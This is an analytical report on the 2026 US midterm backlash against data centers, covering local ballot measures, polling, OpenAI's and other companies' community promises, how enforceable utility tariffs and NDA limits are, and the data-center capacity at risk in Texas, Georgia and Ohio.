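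Data centers are also the only part of the AI business that most towns can vote on. Someone worried about jobs, chatbots or the wealth of tech executives could vote for a ban without ever mentioning noise or water. Chris Lehane of OpenAI similarly called data centers a proxy for wider worries. The local results therefore don't rule out a rejection of AI, but they provide little evidence of one.

### What the campaign ads show

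AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, reported $173 million in spending on ads about data centers, of which Democratic advertisers paid $140 million (81%). Climate Power cites a larger AdImpact total of $311 million in 137 races, with $234 million (75%) from Democrats and $71 million (23%) from Republicans. The two totals probably cover different periods or types of ad. The Associated Press report *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) refers to hundreds of millions of dollars in TV ads, which fits the larger total better.

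Much of the money came late. Campaigns and outside groups spent just over $45 million from January to early September, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Campaigns test their messages before they buy airtime, so the later increase suggests that many strategists expected attacks on data centers to work. Republicans also paid for these attacks, which they would have had little reason to do if voters had cared only about Trump.

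The spending doesn't show that the ads worked. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that these Democrats struggled to stand out because Republicans had also turned against data centers. A simpler explanation may be that parties spend most in close races, where candidates lose more often than in safe ones, whatever their ads are about.

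### What the local measures can show

Local ballot measures are much better evidence of what people think about data centers than candidate races are, because a candidate comes with a party, a record and positions on dozens of issues. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues that data centers played a part in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. They may well have, but voters there were also choosing which party would control the House. A person could vote for every Republican on the ballot and still vote for a local measure to ban data centers.

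They don't remove the influence of party altogether, because a strong year for Democrats also brings more Democrats to the polls. That turnout effect is probably modest. If people voted exactly as they answered the University of Massachusetts survey, a restriction would pass with 52% in a town of only Republicans and 76% in a town of only Democrats.

Across all the local measures, 77% of 265,967 votes favored restriction, according to Slade and colleagues. Other accounts give 77% as an average, but they are probably citing this pooled share. The 77% share is slightly higher than the survey would predict for a town with no Republicans, even though many of these places lean Republican. Either people without a firm opinion mostly voted for restrictions, or these towns were more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole.

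The towns that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than other towns, because residents rarely collect signatures against a data center unless someone has proposed one or they fear that someone will. Petitions put most of the measures on the ballot, and *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) describes how activists helped bring about the votes in ten Ohio communities. Towns that were content with a data center, or had never thought about one, mostly didn't vote. The measures show that organized opponents usually win when they force a vote, but opponents might not win in 40 of 41 American towns chosen at random.

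National polls provide some of the missing evidence, though they vary widely. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a Public First poll that asked about a data center within three miles of respondents' homes. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives results from before and after the election.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Opposed to a local data center |
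|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Slade and colleagues | March | 70% |
| Public First, in Washington Examiner | July | 53% of Harris voters; 33% of Trump voters |
| Rasmussen Reports | July | 52% |
| Barrett and colleagues | August | 65% |
| NBC News exit poll | 3 November | 76% |
| Rasmussen Reports | 15–17 November | 57% |

The exit poll almost matches the 77% in the local votes, which would mean the towns weren't unusual. But the latest Rasmussen poll found 35% in favor, with opponents making up 62% of those with an opinion. By that measure, opposition in the towns was about 15 points higher than in the country as a whole. Both polls show a national majority against a local data center. Opposition also didn't fade in the two weeks after the election, as it might have if people had only been expressing anger at Trump, though he is still president.

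### What each explanation would mean for the companies

Companies can offer more money to improve a data center project's terms, but that doesn't change its location if, for example, the site is near a school.

| What voters rejected | Response it would justify | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Keep existing plans and build ties with Democrats | Opposition eases once he no longer promotes data centers |
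| The terms | Pay all costs, publish usage figures, end NDAs and accept binding agreements | Towns approve projects that come with strong terms |
| The places | Build farther from homes and schools | Opposition falls with distance from the site |
| The AI industry | Accept limits on AI products and on political spending | Opposition continues whatever the terms and site |

OpenAI's promises make most sense if voters rejected the terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, likewise expected the results to push tech companies to negotiate. In Ohio, the industry says it will work to earn local trust, according to Pirani (2026), in *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*. Shortly before the vote, even Trump suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". Musk's plan to build in orbit would suit voters who rejected the places, but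 not those who object to the industry's power. Amazon, Google and Meta haven't said how they interpret the results, which is consistent with any of the four rows.

Ohio's precinct results could rule out some of these explanations with fairly little work. If dislike of Trump drove the vote, support for restrictions should closely follow support for Democratic candidates across precincts. If distance from the proposed site mattered most, support should be highest in the precincts nearest the site, whether they are Republican or Democratic.

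Separating objections to a project's terms from dislike of AI would take a survey experiment. Researchers could describe a data center to respondents and randomly vary details such as its distance from homes, a guarantee on electricity bills, and whether it would train AI models or store hospital records. If the bill guarantee won over many opponents, OpenAI's approach would look promising. If support rose mainly when the building stored hospital records, the main problem would be dislike of AI, which community funds would not fix.

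## Which company moved first, and whether the vote was the cause

OpenAI was the first company to publish new promises to communities after the vote, but it had been working on them since August. Elon Musk had commented on the election more than a day earlier but made no promises.

In the newsletter Implicator.ai on 5 November, Marcus Schuler compared the timestamps of the companies' responses, drew up a table of who had changed course, and called OpenAI the first mover. He presumably meant the first to change policy, since Musk's posts came well before OpenAI's announcement. This is one newsletter's judgment, made two days after the election, when several companies had hardly had time to respond.

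### The order of events

Musk posted his joke about data centers in space at 1:12 a.m. Eastern time on 4 November. That was just over two hours after polls closed in California, the last of the ten states to finish voting on data centers. News reports of his posts appeared about 15 minutes later.

OpenAI's promises became public just after 5 a.m. Eastern on 5 November, in the Reuters story *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers* (Seetharaman, 2026). Nearly 28 hours separate the two.

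| Date (Eastern time) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November, 11 p.m. | California | Polls close |
| 4 November, 1:12 a.m. | Musk | Jokes about data centers in space |
| 4 November | OpenAI | Its president comments on communities; executives reportedly discuss capacity for 2027 |
| 5 November, about 5 a.m. | OpenAI | Promises to host communities and proposed rules become public |
| 6 November | OpenAI | Its finance chief says expansion will continue |
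| 6 November | Musk | Promotes data centers in orbit to investors |
| 11 November | Microsoft | Outlines its existing community promises to CBS News |

Amazon, Google and Meta are missing from the table because they appear to have made no public statement about the results by 5 December.

OpenAI also spoke before it published anything. Seetharaman reports that Greg Brockman, its president, said at a separate event on 4 November that "we need to do a better job of really communicating" how data centers can benefit communities. The documents OpenAI published the next morning went further, promising changes in how it builds.

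### Three ways to count a response

If any public remark counts, Musk was first, with a joke posted on social media at one in the morning, and OpenAI was second later the same day. This is the least interesting way to count, because Musk's joke offered nothing to anyone.

OpenAI was the first company to respond, if a response has to include a new promise. No other company seems to have made one in the following month, so OpenAI would still have been first if it had waited until Thanksgiving.

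The strictest test is whether a company changed a project, such as by moving, shrinking or dropping it. OpenAI came closest in the first few days. Its executives met on 4 November to discuss whether to revise their forecast of computing capacity for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). That article summarized a Wall Street Journal report based on one unnamed person. By 6 November OpenAI had announced no cuts, delays or cancellations.

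That same day Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC that the company would press ahead with its expansion in the United States. She said it would "keep building out those relationships with communities" to get the computing it needs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). This is consistent with the earlier report, because a company can keep expanding and still expect less capacity next year than it had hoped for.

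A revised figure for 2027 would also be weak evidence about the company's two best-known new sites. Radar Digital notes that Georgia Power will deliver electricity to the Effingham County site in phases between 2028 and 2032, so even a long pause in Georgia couldn't reduce what that site supplies in 2027. The Ohio project in Pike County will open in stages through 2032. Any change in the 2027 figure seems more likely to come from Texas, where OpenAI already has a data center running.

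| What counts as a response | First | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Any public remark | Musk, 4 November | OpenAI, later the same day |
| A new promise to communities | OpenAI, 5 November | None found |
| A changed project | None found | None found |

Some projects are in doubt because of the vote, such as Amazon's in Trenton and Sunbury. These aren't company responses, though, because the voters changed the rules and Amazon doesn't appear to have said what it will do.

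All three counts begin on election night, which is a little arbitrary because opposition to data centers had been growing all year. If the count begins with that opposition instead, Microsoft has a good claim to have moved before OpenAI, since it published its promises to communities in January, shortly before OpenAI published its first set.

### What OpenAI had ready before the vote

OpenAI says it scheduled the announcement before the vote. The company has an obvious reason to say so, since a planned announcement looks better than a panicked reaction, but the public record mostly supports the claim.

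The best evidence is the Axios column of 1 November, two days before the election. VandeHei and Allen wrote that OpenAI would begin a policy and publicity campaign right after the midterms, including new community compacts, a proposal for state legislation and a plan to call data centers "AI compute campuses". OpenAI published all of these on 5 November, except the text of any state bill. The column doesn't mention the limits on NDAs or the independent noise studies, so it can't show when OpenAI decided on those.

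According to the column, Chris Lehane and his team had been stockpiling proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged". Seetharaman also dates the work to August. These accounts and Moon's probably all rest on what OpenAI told reporters, so they are less independent than they look. But VandeHei and Allen published theirs before anyone knew the result, so OpenAI could not have invented the plan afterwards.

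OpenAI was already promising an Ohio Community Compact in August, so even the word "compact" is older than the vote. In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) described the company as willing to make commitments to people in Georgia to avoid the opposition that other projects had met.

OpenAI is also unlikely to have prepared the promises after the vote, because only about 30 hours passed between the close of polls in California and the first report of them. In that time it would have had to write national commitments and a separate set of proposed laws, get lawyers and finance staff to approve them, and brief reporters. Seetharaman's story quotes Lehane speaking to reporters, so the briefing took place before 5 a.m. on 5 November.

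There is only thin evidence that OpenAI brought its announcement forward after seeing the results. VandeHei and Allen also wrote that the campaign would start during the lame-duck session of Congress, which was due to open on 9 November, and OpenAI published its promises four days before that. But the column uses "lame-duck session" loosely for all the weeks between the election and the swearing-in of the new Congress, which include 5 November.

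### Expecting a defeat and reacting to one

The vote could still have influenced OpenAI's announcement even though the company planned it beforehand. OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble in the election and may have prepared for it. Voters had sided against data centers in all six local measures earlier in the year, and VandeHei and Allen thought the Democrats would probably win the House.

Lehane was following the campaign closely. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a memo of his that Politico published on 2 November. Lehane wrote that by early October, one in five ads by Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers. Most of October's Democratic ads criticizing data centers ran in a few states where companies are planning and building them, mainly Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. He also cited polling in which 53% of voters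 wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards, while 24% favored a pause. A company that believed those numbers would want to offer safeguards before politicians settled on a pause.

The memo was much less conciliatory than what followed. Lehane wrote that supporting a data center moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", a position candidates would later regret. He warned that the country could lose its lead in AI to China for lack of computing power. He also said OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims about data centers and household electricity bills.

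Three days later, in the LinkedIn post that Sataua reported, Lehane presented the promises as a response to voters. If he meant the result of the vote, that is hard to reconcile with a schedule fixed in advance, but he may have meant the worries that voters had been expressing for months. In either case, OpenAI can present the promises to voters as a response to their concerns and to everyone else as something it had already planned.

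Lehane had told VandeHei and Allen before the vote that the local debates were healthy, and OpenAI's November promises do not endorse a moratorium. It is therefore too simple to say that the results turned him from a critic of moratoriums into a listener. The LinkedIn post may only show him addressing a different audience.

OpenAI would probably have published something very similar even if data centers had won most of the local votes, because the campaign's other aims and stated origins did not depend on how Conneaut or Sunbury voted. The campaign was also about mandatory safeguards for powerful AI systems, help for workers and international standards, and VandeHei and Allen say that OpenAI aimed it partly at people who might run for president in 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its promises as the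 next step after discussions with residents, local leaders, schools and businesses.

The backlash very likely caused the promises. The results of 3 November probably didn't, but they may have affected the announcement's wording, its date or how much attention it got.

The discussion of capacity on 4 November is better evidence of a reaction to the election itself. OpenAI's executives reportedly started assessing the wins of candidates who favor restrictions, and those wins were harder to predict than the local measures. Seetharaman counts the Democratic victories in the Texas, Georgia and Ohio governors' races among the biggest upsets of the election. If the report is accurate, the change of governors made OpenAI look again at its plans.

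Friar's interview may also have been a reaction, but mainly to investors. Shares in data center operators and power companies fell on 4 November as investors bet on tougher permitting and slower construction. Reuters describes OpenAI as moving quickly to counter fears that the industry's growth would slow. A promise to keep building reassures people who finance data centers but may worry those who have just voted against one.

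Other companies had also been preparing for a Democratic victory. VandeHei and Allen cite a 31 October Axios report that Meta was taking steps to strengthen its ties with Democrats. Like OpenAI's, those steps can't have been a reaction to the results.

### Anthropic and AMD

Schuler also recorded companies that hadn't changed course, including Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave no comment.

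We can't learn much from either entry. An executive may decline to comment because the company has no view, because it is still working one out, or because a reporter called at a bad time. Two days is also a short time to change course on buildings that take years to plan.

AMD sells processors to the companies that fill data centers, so it would lose sales if towns blocked enough new sites, but it rarely has to ask a town council for land or water. It therefore has less to change than the other companies do. Anthropic depends more directly on new data centers, including those that Amazon and Google build, so a promise from it to host communities would mean more.

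### What speed can show

A quick response mostly shows that a company was prepared. OpenAI could publish within two days because it had spent about three months on the material. Its policy staff were working on it in August, which suggests that the company saw local opposition as more than a passing nuisance.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement doesn't show whether the company means to keep its promises. A company that wanted only good headlines would also prepare early and publish while reporters were writing about the vote. Ranking companies by when they announced could put one near the bottom because it spent months working out the details with a county's engineers first. Amazon announced its $1 billion community fund a month before the election, so a ranking that starts when the polls closed leaves it out.

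Dated drafts would mostly settle whether the vote caused OpenAI's promises. If an October draft already limited NDAs and required noise studies, the results didn't produce those terms. If OpenAI added the terms on 4 November, the results probably did produce them. A second, less generous version written in case the elections went better would be even more revealing. The invitation to the press briefing would show when the company set the date. OpenAI published both documents as PDFs, which often include a creation date that anyone can look up, although re-exporting a file usually resets it.

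Changes to projects would appear mostly in public records, such as zoning applications, air permits and requests to utilities for power. A single withdrawal would be weak evidence that the vote was the cause, because companies also drop sites when financing falls through or a utility can't supply enough electricity. The evidence would be stronger if a company withdrew or shrank several projects in Texas, Georgia and Ohio after 3 November but left similar ones unchanged in states where the election changed little.

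## Whether the companies' promises can be enforced

Most of the companies' promises are public pledges, which a town would struggle to enforce in court. OpenAI's National Community Compact appears to be one too. Its wording excludes the company's 8-gigawatt site in Pike County, Ohio, because another company will own the site. The promise to pay for electricity and work on the grid is the most likely to become binding, since utilities can write it into their rates, as at least one in Ohio already has.

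### From pledge to statute

A promise to a community can take several legal forms, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | Who can enforce it | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Almost nobody | Bad publicity and a harder time at the next site |
| Community benefits agreement | The groups or governments that signed it | A court awards money or orders the company to perform |
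| Permit condition | The city, county or state agency that issued the permit | Fines, an order to stop work, or loss of the permit |
| Utility tariff or contract | The utility, under a state regulator | The utility draws on the company's collateral or cuts off its power |
| Statute | Usually an agency or attorney general, sometimes residents | Penalties or a court order |

American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return or reasonably relied on it. A town that has signed nothing with OpenAI would have trouble showing either. Companies still have some reason to keep their pledges, because they need more land. Balaji Tammabattula, an executive at the data center developer BaRupOn, told the Associated Press that "it's impossible to build" without communities, as Levy and Huamani (2026) reported in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising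 hosts more money*. A company that wants twenty more sites has a good reason to behave well at the first, but that reason weakens once it has finished building.

If a coalition of residents signs a community benefits agreement, it can sue to enforce it even if the council doesn't want to. The terms have to be specific, because a judge can enforce "$2 million to the school district by 1 July each year" much more easily than "support for local schools". A good agreement also binds anyone who later buys the site.

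Permit conditions usually stay with a project when it changes hands, but the law limits what they can require. Under Supreme Court rulings, a government can demand land or money in exchange for a permit only if the demand relates to the project's effects and is roughly proportional to them. A city could make a developer pay for the road its trucks will wear out, but it would have a much harder time demanding free school meals. Officials may also hesitate to enforce conditions against a company that is the town's largest taxpayer.

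A tariff applies to every customer in a category, whatever each one has promised. A private contract with the utility can include the same protections, but residents often can't check whether it does. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) said that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential.

A statute can bind every developer without their consent, but some statutes require very little. InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by TIME, reports that the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act in September. The bill would require states to consider standards that make large electricity users pay the extra costs they cause, but states wouldn't have to adopt any. Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS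 News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. A tariff backed by a company's cash would protect ratepayers better than that bill.

### Pike County and the words "owns and operates"

OpenAI's compact covers future US campuses that the company owns and operates. According to OpenAI's August announcement, SB Energy will build, own and operate the Pike County data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, so the compact, read literally, doesn't apply there. It doesn't seem to apply in Saline Township, Michigan, either, where Related Digital is the developer.

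OpenAI had already made separate promises for Pike County. They cover some of the same ground:

| Promise in the national compact | In OpenAI's August statement on Pike County? |
|---|---|
| Pay for electricity and the infrastructure it requires | Yes, with SB Energy paying for grid upgrades and new transmission lines |
| Financial assurances in case the project shrinks or ends | No |
| Water plan | Partly: closed-loop cooling, with expected use published once the design is final |
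| Report electricity and water use | Yes, every year, along with local hiring and community investment |
| Independent noise studies | No |
| Limits on NDAs | No |
| A local compact | Yes, but still to be written |

OpenAI will also put $40 million into a community grant fund, on top of $40 million from SB Energy, and give students across Ohio $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool. It counts all of this as more than $160 million in benefits. About half of that total is credits for OpenAI's own product, valued at the price OpenAI sets, and credits that students never use will cost it almost nothing.

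Financial assurances are the most important omission. OpenAI will start paying only as SB Energy completes capacity. If either company ran into financial trouble before then, SB Energy and its backers would take the first loss. The chipmaker Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Ratepayers could bear losses next if the utility had built lines for the site and SB Energy was paying for them over time. They are much safer if SB Energy pays up front. In its statement, OpenAI promises to cover the full cost but gives no payment schedule.

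The statement also describes what SB Energy will do, which makes it harder to hold OpenAI responsible. The lease may well contain strict terms on grid costs, but residents normally couldn't enforce a lease between two companies unless it was written partly for their benefit.

OpenAI has a fair reason for limiting its promises to sites it controls. A tenant usually doesn't apply for the permits, sign the utility contract or choose the generators. But a tenant that takes 8 gigawatts has enormous leverage before it signs the lease. OpenAI could promise to lease only from developers that accept the compact's terms, which would cover most of what its promises now leave out. The Ohio Community Compact could do the same for Pike County if SB Energy signs it and it gives the county or residents a right to enforce it.

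### The exceptions to the promise on secrecy

OpenAI says it won't require public officials to sign an NDA as a condition of talks, but it keeps exceptions for security, trade secrets and competitively sensitive information. The security exception is the easiest to accept, since residents rarely need to know details such as camera locations. Most states legally define a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, which is a test a judge can apply.

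"Competitively sensitive" is much looser. Nearly everything about a planned data center would interest a competitor, including its location, its size and the price of the land. A company acting in good faith could apply that label to most of what residents want to know.

Much therefore depends on who decides what is confidential. Under state public records laws, a company can typically ask an agency to withhold a trade secret, and a resident can ask a court to overrule the agency. An official who has signed an NDA may stay quiet to avoid a lawsuit, even where the law would allow disclosure. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by listing facts it will never treat as confidential, such as its own name, the site's acreage, peak power and water demand, the number of generators and any tax break it wants.

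The promise also covers only public officials. The senators who investigated data center companies this year also described NDAs with utilities, landowners and other commercial partners, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (2026). Levy and Huamani describe technology companies using code names while developers deal with the local government. A developer could keep its client's name from a council this way without an NDA. If the developer also owned the finished site, OpenAI's compact wouldn't apply.

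State law could reach those developers too. Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* makes the case for states to restrict data center NDAs.

### How a data center raises other customers' bills

A data center can pay for every unit of electricity it uses and still make other people's bills go up, because those bills also pay for equipment. The cost moves in steps:

1. A developer asks for power, and the utility builds substations, lines and sometimes power plants before the data center opens. Utilities largely fund this work up front, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office explains.
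2. Regulators let the utility recover the money, with a return for its investors, and divide the cost among groups of customers, often by how much power each group uses at the busiest times.
3. If the data center opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens, the other customers can end up with its share the next time regulators set rates.

Suppose a utility with one million other customers spends $300 million on a power line and a substation for one data center. To recover that cost and provide its investors' return, it expects to collect $30 million a year for 30 years. The developer cancels just before opening and owes nothing for electricity because it has used none. If regulators let the utility pass on the whole cost, each of the other customers pays $30 a year, or $900 over the 30 years, for unused equipment.

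Costs can also shift to other customers when the data center opens on time and pays every bill. For example, a data center might make a $100 million regional power line necessary, and the line might be worth $30 million to everyone else because it prevents some outages. If regulators divide the cost by share of demand and the data center accounts for 10%, it pays $10 million, and the other customers pay $90 million for something worth $30 million to them.

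Rising demand can also push up the wholesale price of electricity. Levy and Huamani report that data center demand began raising bills last year across a 13-state grid from Illinois to New Jersey.

### A real tariff, in Ohio

In October 2025, the *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills* (2025) from Representative Kevin Mullin's office named three possible protections: minimum usage commitments, separate rate classes and upfront cost recovery. A separate rate class isn't enough by itself, because someone still has to pay for the equipment left behind if a company abandons its data center. Senators pointed out in January that a separate rate class wouldn't protect other customers in that case, according to Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026).

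In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulators approved a tariff for new data centers above 25 megawatts served by AEP Ohio, which delivers electricity in much of the state. A data center must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. The owner must show that it can afford these payments and must pay an exit fee if it cancels. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include the largest technology companies, objected that the tariff singled out data centers.

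In the example of the $300 million line and substation, a data center that opened and then stood idle would still owe a minimum payment of 85% of the $30 million, or $25.5 million a year (ignoring the ramp-up). Other customers would pay $4.50 each, instead of $30 without the minimum.

If the developer canceled, the result would depend on the exit fee. For example, a fee of three years' minimum payments would bring in $76.5 million, enough to cover the cost of the equipment for about two and a half years. The utility might find another customer for the equipment in that time.

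The fee is only useful if the utility can collect it. Developers often create a separate company for each data center, and a company with no other assets can go bankrupt and leave the fee unpaid. Collateral, like the financial assurances in OpenAI's compact, gives the utility something to collect if that happens.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio said requests for data center power had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13, presumably because many speculative projects dropped out.

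The tariff binds whoever takes the service, which avoids the problem with OpenAI's wording. In Pike County, OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely through existing AEP infrastructure. OpenAI didn't name the rate in its announcement, but if SB Energy takes that power under the tariff, it will have to pay for at least 680 megawatts once the ramp-up ends, whoever owns the building. A tariff could matter more here than permit conditions because part of the site is federal land, where local zoning often has less force.

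Even a good tariff offers incomplete protection. In the example, a data center that left after 12 years would leave 18 years of payments, or $540 million, still to be made. AEP Ohio's tariff also doesn't address higher wholesale prices, because the utility only delivers electricity, which its customers buy through a competitive market. Regulators can also rewrite a tariff. Democrats now hold three of the five seats on Georgia's elected utility commission, as Ruddock notes, and they may well want stricter terms.

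### What the companies told the senators

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, spent nearly a year asking data center companies about these costs. In December 2025 they wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and to CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, which rent out computing power or data center space (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role*, 2025). They did not write to OpenAI or Musk's companies, so those companies' promises haven't had the same scrutiny.

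Google said in its first reply, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published, that it, rather than local residents, "pays for any new grid infrastructure required for our growth". Warren answered that Google knew the difference between paying its electricity bill and fully covering the cost of upgrades. Axios reported that the companies didn't answer questions about the rates in their utility contracts.

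The senators released their findings on 9 October. According to InternetUA, none of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all the new energy infrastructure its data center makes necessary. They were willing to cover the direct costs of serving their sites, but argued that new power plants and lines could also benefit other customers. EconoTimes also reports that they were willing to pay for equipment dedicated to their sites but opposed being required to cover the full cost of wider grid improvements.

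The companies have a point about shared benefits. In the example of the $100 million regional line, the data center would pay the full amount under the senators' principle, and other customers would get $30 million of benefit for free. Subtracting that benefit would still leave the data center paying $70 million, seven times what it paid in the example. Shared benefits therefore justify a discount on the wider costs, but not leaving most of them to other customers.

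Their position is also hard to reconcile with the White House pledge, in which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft promised in March to pay for all the power delivery upgrades their data centers require. The two are consistent if "require" covers only the equipment that serves a single site. If it also covers the regional line, the companies opposed a legal requirement to make payments that they promised voluntarily.

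The utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and analysts think the main reason is Meta's data center there. The purchase could add $8 to $13 a month to an average Entergy customer's bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible for those costs. If the analysts are right, households across Entergy's service area would help pay for a project whose tax benefits go mostly to one parish.

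Microsoft told the senators it would stop requiring local governments to sign NDAs, and says it is also working to end those already in force worldwide. Amazon had already announced a change of policy. Warren's news release, listed by Targeted News Service, announced that the companies would continue using NDAs, which was too sweeping for their dealings with public officials.

Accounts of Google's position conflict. InternetUA reported on 9 October that Google and Meta had not agreed to give up local NDAs. By 22 October, Levy and Huamani had reported that Google had stopped requiring government officials to sign NDAs, while EconoTimes wrote that Google "will end them". Google probably changed its policy after replying to the senators. Meta says it is reviewing its use of NDAs.

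Google promised in October to pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of all its new data center campuses. Microsoft had already said it wouldn't ask towns for lower property tax rates. The senators' report suggests that neither promise covers what may be the most valuable tax break, the sales tax exemption on computer equipment. The report estimates that graphics processors make up about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data center, or $3.9 billion of every $10 billion spent. At Texas's state sales tax rate of 6.25%, the exemption on those chips would save the owner about $244 million, and it could save more each time the owner replaces them.

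The senators found that developers emphasize construction jobs when they seek tax breaks, and several companies refused to give full figures for permanent staff. Some estimated roughly one permanent worker per megawatt. OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term jobs in Pike County, or about one for every 3.2 megawatts. Unless a company commits to a specific number of permanent jobs, a clawback can't apply if it creates too few.

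*Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026) summarized the senators' argument as being that the companies are misleading the public about costs and benefits. The companies' replies on infrastructure support the narrower criticism that they say they pay their own way but define their costs in a way many ratepayers wouldn't recognize.

### Voluntary promises as a first step

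The companies can fairly reply that a voluntary promise is a start, since it can take effect the day a company makes it, while legislation may take years. Residents can also quote the promise back to the company, and a company that has promised to pay its full costs will find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring that. OpenAI asks for such laws in its blueprint.

On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to open debate on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would require AI companies and data center developers to pay for the power and grid improvements their sites need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists Warren and Van Hollen among the 25. The headline is unfair to them because much of the bill is about speeding up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, and a senator could object to that while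 wanting data centers to pay.

Critics say the companies' promises get vaguer, or disappear, when someone tries to make them binding. Blumenthal said in January that the companies' replies did "nothing to assure families" about utility bills, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group opposing a potential Amazon-backed project in rural Pennsylvania, told Levy and Huamani that Amazon's commitments are "propaganda". Kathryn Hoffman, who runs a Minnesota environmental group that has sued over two prospective Google data centers, sees more public relations from Google but no more disclosure of critical details.

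OpenAI's request for legislation is a good answer to Burleigh's complaint, but a company that helps write a law can also help choose its definitions. A law requiring developers to pay for "their" infrastructure would change little if that term covered only the on-site substation. The main test of any model bill from OpenAI will be whether it covers wider grid costs and leased sites.

Better information would help settle who is right. In April, Warren's office described plans for a mandatory federal survey of data centers' energy use. Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of Congress on 3 January. Warren and her colleagues could only ask for the utility contracts, but a committee could demand them and find out how many already require minimum payments and collateral. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) include data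 centers among the subjects they are tracking.

Before rezoning land for OpenAI, a town council can ask the company to put the compact's promises into a signed agreement that the town can enforce in court. Councils can do this without waiting for Congress. OpenAI would have a hard time explaining a refusal because it has already published the terms.

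## Where the companies can build after the vote

Companies can still finish most of the data centers they plan to open in 2027, because construction has already started. The election mainly threatens projects due in 2028 or later, especially in Texas, and these are more at risk of being delayed than canceled. Texas regulators began issuing permits again in mid-November, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa can try to stop the permitting when she takes office on 19 January.

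### How much capacity the results affect

Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned US data center capacity is in states where Democrats could now restrict data centers, including about 25% in Texas, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026). The Chinese news agency Cailian Press, in *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延，华尔街机构警告* (2026), puts Texas's share at 26.7%, a figure it attributes to the energy data platform Cleanview.

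Planned capacity includes many projects that will never open. Wells Fargo counts about 81 gigawatts of planned projects in Texas, roughly 20% of its national total. That implies about 405 gigawatts nationwide, four times the 100 gigawatts the country would pass by 2030 under OpenAI's preferred projection.

Texas, Georgia and Ohio alone may hold over 40% of planned capacity. This is plausible on Goldman's data, where Georgia and Ohio would need just over 13% between them to bring the total above 40%. It is less likely on Wells Fargo's data. The bank puts Texas's share at more than twice Georgia's, so Georgia has less than 10% and Ohio would need more than 10%.

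The research firm SemiAnalysis counts only the capacity it expects to open each year. Its paper *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the top 20 states will add 33.8 gigawatts in 2027, about three-quarters of it already under construction. For 2028, it forecasts 62.2 gigawatts across the United States, most of it at sites where construction hasn't started.

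News reports credit SemiAnalysis with two figures for Texas's share of the 2028 additions, 41% in Curi and nearly 30% in Cailian Press. Both probably describe the same gigawatts, with 41% being Texas's share of the additions in the 13 states that Barkin and colleagues tracked and nearly 30% its share of the national total. Those states account for 43.5 of the 62.2 gigawatts nationwide, and 41% of 43.5 is 17.8 gigawatts, or 29% of 62.2.

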